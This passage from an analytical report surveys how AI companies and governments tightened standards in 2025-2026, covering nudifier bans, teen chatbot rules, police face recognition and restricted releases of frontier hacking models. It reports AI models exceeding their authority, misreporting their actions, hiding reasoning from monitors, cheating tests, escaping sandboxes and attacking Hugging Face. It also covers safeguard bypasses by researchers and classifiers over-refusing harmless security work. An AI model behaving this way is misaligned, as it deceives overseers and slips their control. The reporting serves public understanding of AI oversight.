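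The ban applies to systems that companies sell for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The safeguards rule matters most for large developers. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted in 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), thinks it can apply to an ordinary image generator if users can predictably get such pictures from it without major technical changes.

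The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten largest nudifier sites were still online that day, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. The Austrian Green party concluded that none of the sites tested had effective safeguards (Grüne, 2026). Mantzarlis wrote, more cautiously, that outsiders couldn't verify the safeguards. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still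 online*, 2026), so even perfect enforcement in Europe would have affected only about a sixth of their traffic.

Enforcement had obvious gaps on the ban's first day, though that is too early to call it a failure. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The one site that seemed to have disappeared was governed by Estonian law, so European authorities could easily act against it, but other sites may be much harder to trace and fine.

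The ban may do more to restrain large companies. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum fine of €1.4 billion, far more than a spicy setting is likely to earn in Europe. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the rule to "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures".

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

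Chatbots for minors never had much of a standard to loosen. Character.AI admitted teenagers almost from the start, and in 2023 Snapchat gave its young users a chatbot called My AI. Meta shows the clearest sign of competitive loosening. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to relax the limits on the company's chatbots to make them more engaging, because he didn't want to miss this trend as he had missed Snapchat and TikTok. The newspaper had also tested the chatbots, and Meta dismissed the tests as artificial. In August Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage.

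In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI. The following month, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

| Date | Change |
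|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate, more restrictive model for under-18s |
| August 2025 | Meta says it will train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect |
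| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages, and Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters |

Character.AI tightened its standards first, about eight months before Meta, and went furthest. In November 2025 it stopped letting minors talk to its chatbots, a main feature of its product. It had announced the change in October amid lawsuits and pressure from regulators (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Until the ban took effect, it limited minors' daily chat time (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

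Meta's suspension three months later looks a little like copying, but Meta described it as temporary, until it had a new version with parental controls, and teenagers could still use its general assistant. OpenAI still allows minors, with stricter settings for users it believes are under 18. All three companies faced lawsuits or regulators over the same problem, which explains the timing at least as well as Character.AI's example does.

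SB 243 is less strict than Character.AI's own policy. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Character.AI could readmit teenagers without breaking SB 243 if it met the law's conditions.

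A duty that depends on knowing a user's age also gives a company a reason not to find out. Australia has gone further, and since March 2026 its industry codes have required AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children.

Character.AI's rule seems to have held. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, lists it as in force and describes a restricted version for teenagers with a two-hour daily limit. The rule depends on the company's ability to recognise minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that people questioned this ability as soon as the company announced the plan. A teenager who fails the check can try a smaller companion app or run an open-weight model at home. xAI has blocked its companion Ani from sexually explicit conversations with British users, but Ofcom's statement mentions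 no such limit elsewhere.

### Three face-recognition bans in four days

The oldest of these changes has had more than six years to unravel. Amazon began marketing its face-recognition service, Rekognition, to police departments soon after launching it in 2016, and specialist suppliers were already selling to them. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii. The systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. (The test covered guessing gender, not matching identities.)

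Sales to the police continued after that evidence appeared. The companies acted two years later, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the country. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and the next day Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a national law governed the technology.

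IBM's decision probably put pressure on the others, since they followed so quickly, although all three were also responding to the same protests. The companies gave up different amounts of business. IBM had only a small business in the field, and Microsoft said it wasn't selling face recognition to American police departments anyway. Amazon did have police customers, but at first it gave them up for only a year.

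In 2021 Amazon extended its suspension until further notice. Five years after Microsoft's promise, Congress had still not passed the law that the company had set as its condition. In 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban for American police to the terms of its service for OpenAI models. None of the three companies had publicly dropped its restriction by the end of 2025.

The restrictions have limits, though. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had renounced. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to analyse images and video. Rekognition can also find objects such as weapons, so the FBI's use didn't necessarily break Amazon's rule on comparing faces.

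Police departments could still buy face recognition from Clearview AI, the Japanese company NEC and the French company Idemia. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its service. The best-known companies had kept their promises for years, but the suppliers that mattered most to the police had not followed them.

Some American cities banned police use of face recognition outright, beginning with San Francisco in 2019. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 but loosened it two years later, so legal restrictions can weaken too. The EU has prohibited police from using real-time face recognition in public since February 2025, with exceptions for threats such as terrorist attacks, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). The EU also bans tools that build databases by indiscriminately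 collecting faces from the internet, as Clearview did.

### One firm or the whole market

| | Sexual images | Chatbots for minors | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' response | Large rivals already had stricter rules | Meta and OpenAI tightened, but less than Character.AI | Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM, but specialists didn't |
| Binding law | EU ban since December 2026 | Narrower than Character.AI's own rule in California | City bans and EU limits |
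| Remaining suppliers | Nudifier sites and open models | Smaller apps and open models | Clearview, NEC and Idemia |

Only the chatbot case comes close to an industry-wide tightening, and even there the companies settled on different rules. That case fits the pessimists' weaker claim that standards recover only under outside pressure. The face-recognition case fits the claim less well, because no law forced the three companies to act or has since forced them to keep their promises. But two of them gave up little business with American police, so their example is weak evidence of what a company would do if it stood to lose most of its income.

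X voluntarily imposed its first limit eight days after Musk's bikini picture, while the EU ban came eleven months after the scandal. Until then, the public depended on whatever xAI chose to restrict. The law's advantage is that xAI can't simply reintroduce the feature in Europe when attention moves elsewhere.

Getting every supplier to stop is easier when the customers are few and easy to identify. A city that forbids its police to use face recognition cuts off Clearview, NEC and every other vendor without having to find any of them. Nudifier sites have millions of anonymous users, and Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a newcomer needs only an email address to get the first few pictures free. Governments can still put pressure on the app stores, search engines and payment companies that connect these sites with their customers, but there is no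 such intermediary when someone runs an open image model on a home computer.

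## How public access to the most capable models was narrowed in 2026

Grok's image editing and Character.AI's open-ended chats were already popular when the companies restricted them. In 2026, the leading American developers also began restricting some models before the public had used them. For more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, they had normally opened a new model to anyone who signed up or paid. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) compares the newer practice to selling medicines, which companies test in phases, or weapons, which only approved buyers can get.

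A company can withhold a whole model or only some of its functions. To withhold functions, it can offer one version of the model to everybody, with filters that block dangerous requests, and another to vetted customers, with fewer filters. People who never ask about hacking or viruses may hardly notice the difference.

### Fifty partners for Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a small group of organisations instead of the public. It was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted that day, the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before similar models spread.

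The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards needed to give everyone such abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

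A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which went only to a few Glasswing partners. But Fable 5 didn't offer the abilities that had worried Anthropic. Its classifiers blocked dangerous requests, along with a good deal of harmless security work, because Anthropic still couldn't separate attackers from defenders precisely. The company had deliberately made its safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

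The public had waited 63 days for a model of this class and got it without its most sensitive functions. That arrangement was still in place in mid-November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the newest version as available to vetted organisations. Everyone else could use its public counterpart, Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's models for vetted users

On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security tasks. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to extend its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams once they had proved who they were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

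By itself, GPT-5.4-Cyber widened access. Ordinary users kept the standard GPT-5.4, and defenders who passed the checks could do more than before. But the release also helped establish the practice of giving different people different versions of a model.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber and, in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had been running into refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The August model could find unknown flaws and chain several together into an attack, and OpenAI reserved it for partners in the highest tier of its Daybreak programme, as Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* explained. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's comparison of its own models with competitors'.

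In biology, OpenAI withheld a whole model from the general public. On 16 April it launched GPT-Rosalind, designed for life-sciences research, for "qualified customers" including Moderna, Amgen and the Allen Institute. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on biological training data for AI, because people might use the resulting models to design dangerous pathogens. The Decoder reported that at launch OpenAI admitted only organisations in the United States, though anyone could use a free research plugin with its standard models. OpenAI's *Request access* page describes Rosalind as a research preview for eligible institutions. By November Anthropic was vetting life scientists for Mythos 5.2 in much the same way.

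### Up to 30 days for the government

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

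Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after the partners get the model.

The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangement. The government intervened in two releases before the end of June.

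### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

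The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company repeated the work with other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

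The marginal-risk argument seems fairly strong here, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding more often. Fable 5 then refused help that anyone could get by downloading Kimi K2.7, so the government had raised one company's standard without raising the industry's floor.

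Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, a standard another company couldn't test its own model against.

Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government approved it for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and two weeks later Anthropic still couldn't offer it much more widely.

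Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis. It warned that if the government recalled every model that could be tricked in one narrow way, no frontier developer could release anything new. That follows if officials really meant to apply so strict a rule, since Anthropic also thinks no company can currently make a model completely resistant to such tricks. But officials may only have wanted time to examine one alarming report.

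### The government's customer list for GPT-5.6

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

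OpenAI began the preview two days later with about 20 partners. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 9 July, after 13 days, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public with the administration's approval, as Quartz (2026) reported.

The preview is hard to explain by capability alone because it covered all three sizes of the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle size, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public. But it also says all three had improved at hacking, so officials may have had some reason to be cautious about Terra too.

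In the same announcement, OpenAI said this kind of government process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to the Reuters report that TechCentral carried.

The restricted preview lasted 13 days, almost a fifth of the 69 days between its start and the day OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. If every release worked this way, customers not on the preview list would often be using the previous model.

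Altman's complaint about the choice of customers is more serious. OpenAI was already selecting users for its own cyber models, so it can't object to selection in principle. But OpenAI didn't name the 20 partners, so outsiders couldn't tell whom officials had favoured or why. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding, which would give the government a financial interest in a company whose releases it reviews.

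The government's list had not clearly become the default by the autumn. OpenAI presented the limits on Astra as its own decision.

### Which Astra functions OpenAI reserved

On 3 September, two days after rating Astra Critical for hacking, OpenAI began releasing the model to organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

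The public waited days for most of Astra, but OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that these included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI wouldn't name the others. The company planned to expand access through another tier, Daybreak Blue, when it was confident in the safeguards, but gave no date.

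For the public version, OpenAI relied partly on training the model to refuse. On a set of prompts that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and nothing else stood in the way, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

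1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

OpenAI also runs classifiers over the model's answers, reviews suspicious accounts, and has trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company considers high-risk. The calculation shows only why OpenAI couldn't depend on refusals alone.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, news broke that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

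In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but less likely to give up on a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that works around obstacles may also work around those its user put there on purpose.

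OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers. Checking their identities would not have helped, because the danger came from what the model might do while working for an honest user. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* that OpenAI kept refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. In November, OpenAI was still withholding GPT-6.1.

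The decision must have been awkward so close to the conference. But customers don't want software that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. Shelving a model that customers would have been happy with would have been stronger evidence of restraint.

Google introduced its own restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon, that week. It gave the model first to security workers selected through a programme called Fairwind. According to Xataka, paying customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get it after it passed more safety tests. Anthropic's mid-November comparison of leading models included another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, but not Argon.

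| Model | First outside users | What the public couldn't use | When the public got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | The whole model | Fable 5 came out after 63 days, with hacking functions blocked |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified defenders | The permissive variant only | The standard GPT-5.4 remained available |
| GPT-Rosalind | Qualified American organisations | The whole model | No public release announced at launch |
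| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, for three days | The whole model from 12 June | It returned after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | All three sizes | After 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations | Advanced hacking functions | Within days for paying users, by OpenAI's plan |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | The whole model | Still held back in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected security workers | The whole model at first | Planned for paying users after more tests |

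### Capability, pressure, incidents or copying

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview eight weeks before the executive order and about three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so neither event can explain how the change began. Anthropic's earlier measurements are a better explanation. The 10,000 flaws its partners found give those measurements some outside support, though Anthropic published the total.

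OpenAI also based its rating of Astra on specific tests. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

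Government pressure better explains what happened in June and July. OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level, and Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe enough to sell. Both companies restricted access when the government intervened and restored it when officials agreed. These two cases fit the pessimists' weaker claim, that standards recover only under outside force. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview doesn't fit that claim, because no law or order required it.

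OpenAI paused some work on Astra after the Hugging Face break-in. Such incidents affected how the company developed its models more than who could use them. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

Xataka suggests that restricted access also protects a company's lead. The same week that Google introduced Argon, OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it blamed partly on people linked to Moonshot AI. Fear of copying may well have encouraged secrecy, but it doesn't explain which capabilities these companies withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to Fable 5 and Astra even though a rival could learn a great deal from either model. They mostly withheld capabilities in hacking and biology, where misuse worried them most.

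OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep vetting customers for the restricted functions, even if the original concern fades. Fortune reported that the company regarded cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A tool is worth more to a security team if attackers can't buy it.

The order of events makes it plausible that the three companies copied one another. Semafor wrote in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that Astra's release echoed that of Mythos, and Google's Fairwind followed a similar design. However, OpenAI had its access programme before Anthropic announced Glasswing. All three companies also had models with similar abilities and dealt with the same government, so they might have restricted access without a rival's example.

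### How much the public lost

For most purposes, the public lost very little. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research using software tools, and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards activate. Delays in releasing whole models were also short, except for Mythos Preview.

The tightening is easier to see in hacking, where Anthropic has limited its strongest functions to vetted users through four versions of Mythos, from April to at least mid-November. It has also extended the restriction to cheaper models. Security teams now have to apply for the advanced functions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are otherwise on general sale.

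On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Opus 5.5, an ordinary product, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7 percent. If Anthropic had restricted only the models with Mythos in their name, the restriction would have lost its purpose within months.

More people could also pass the checks by then. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and about 200 could have it after the June expansion. Anthropic wanted to reach many more, and estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Vetting that many applicants could become a formality, though verifying their identities would still make it easier to trace anyone who misused the model.

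All these examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It isn't clear that xAI or Meta adopted similar limits, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks before publishing its weights. Since the best open models trail the closed ones by months, restricting access mostly delays when similar capabilities become widely available. In June Anthropic expected rivals to need at least six months to match Mythos. By the end of that month OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic's head start was probably shorter than it expected, though one benchmark doesn't prove that the models were equal.

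Narrower access also makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims. Google published Argon's test results itself, and Xataka points out that few independent researchers could verify them while access was so limited. Xataka objects that the industry is asking for trust just as it makes verification harder.

Government testers are partly an exception. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AISI for evaluation. AISI's later work on Astra shows how useful such testing can be, because without it the public would have heard only OpenAI's more reassuring result. OpenAI had set traps to test whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of those tests and Astra never did, so OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. But Mint reported that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised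 attacks on a simulated software supply chain. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results can be right.

A university researcher without an invitation can't do that kind of work on a restricted model. The company or government that chooses the testers also influences which problems are discovered.

### Models that may never come out

By November, some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with these debates. They said many employees at both companies no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

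Their worries start with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. A more capable model is better at cheating on those tests, and it may bypass a safety rule if that earns a higher score. Researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was monitoring them.

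The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models they described. Two dozen people are also too few to show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees. But some of what they said fits public events. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had already described a long-running internal model that got around its restrictions.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model for more security work. Some employees were unconvinced and feared that executives would put profits first.

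In its reply, Anthropic identifies the main weakness of keeping the best models inside the companies. The plan would protect the public from people who misuse a model, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control. It also might not slow the race, because each company could use its best model to build the next one. The plan would also weaken OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, because no one can learn from public use of an unreleased model.

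Mills describes the possibility that the companies will keep their most advanced models to themselves and sell products made with the models' help. Customers might then receive a scientific result or finished software without using the model behind it. California's law requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, so a model that never leaves the company might never have one.

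## What it would take to raise a standard across the whole industry

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company pausing alone could leave the world less safe. At the time, there was almost no evidence either way. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work, though no law required it. By the end of November, their leaders were proposing limits for the whole industry.

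### Two companies slow down

OpenAI stopped first, pausing frontier training efforts in August and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped for two weeks all training aimed at preparing models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

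In September another agent got out of a training sandbox and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the suspension came "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

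Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause cost. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan that month because it was so short of computing power. A pause in training may free some computers for paying customers, which would offset part of the loss.

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

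Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month gap.

The best-documented evidence that rivals carried on is weak. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google may have finished training them before OpenAI's pause in September, and all four came out before Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Still, no other large developer seems to have announced a comparable halt to training.

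The two companies don't seem to have been following each other either. OpenAI acted after its agents escaped, while Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay. So the pauses show that a leading company can slow down for some weeks without a rival's promise to do the same, but not that its example will slow anyone else or that it could sustain a pause for a year.

Anthropic also avoided committing itself to restraint. Its share prospectus stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes in an essay on OpenAI's proposals. A company has good legal reasons to write that for investors, but a competitor reading it has little reason to expect Anthropic to wait.

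### Four proposals compared

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

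The companies' own proposals came two months later. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers promise not to cross "common limits" until they can monitor their models better. Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

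Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same day. He wants Congress to turn five principles into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to slow frontier AI development as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee.

| Proposal | What it limits | How to measure it | Who checks | What happens to a firm that refuses |
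|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No common capability limit; it covers companies' internal controls | Standards that the companies have yet to agree | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Pachocki | Development beyond an agreed level | Perplexity and other measurements | Left open | Left open |
| OpenAI, 30 November | How far AI exceeds human abilities | Perplexity and other evaluations | Left open | Left open |
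| Amodei | Training, internal use and release of dangerous models | Risk assessments, tests and capability thresholds | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block the model |

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be. They do say it should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

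Amodei's speed limit addresses a different risk. Companies increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones, and he fears that this work could become too fast for people to follow. His proposed law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for it, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. The Straits Times reported that the company may lengthen the wait.

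### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this score, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure of the next piece as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. At 0.76, the figure is about 2.1 options. Pachocki says a model at about that level began solving open problems in mathematics, even though the improvement sounds small. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

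The scores are hard to compare between companies because models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 760 units. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its error per token is 0.76. The other splits it into 1,300 and scores 0.58, which would put it well below a limit of 0.68 even though it predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. Dividing the total error by the passage's size in bytes would remove this particular distortion.

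A fair comparison also needs the same test text. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and outsiders can't verify the results. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample and published a score of 0.819. The figures are directly comparable because Microsoft splits text the same way, but few competitors will share private test data with each other.

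This is also a small example of a company copying a rival's openness instead of its shortcuts. Anthropic had not published similar figures by the end of November. It had recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have made it risky to publish them before 14 December.

A larger weakness is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released nearly three years apart but have similar scores, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki himself lists this problem and the difficulty of comparing laboratories in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces.

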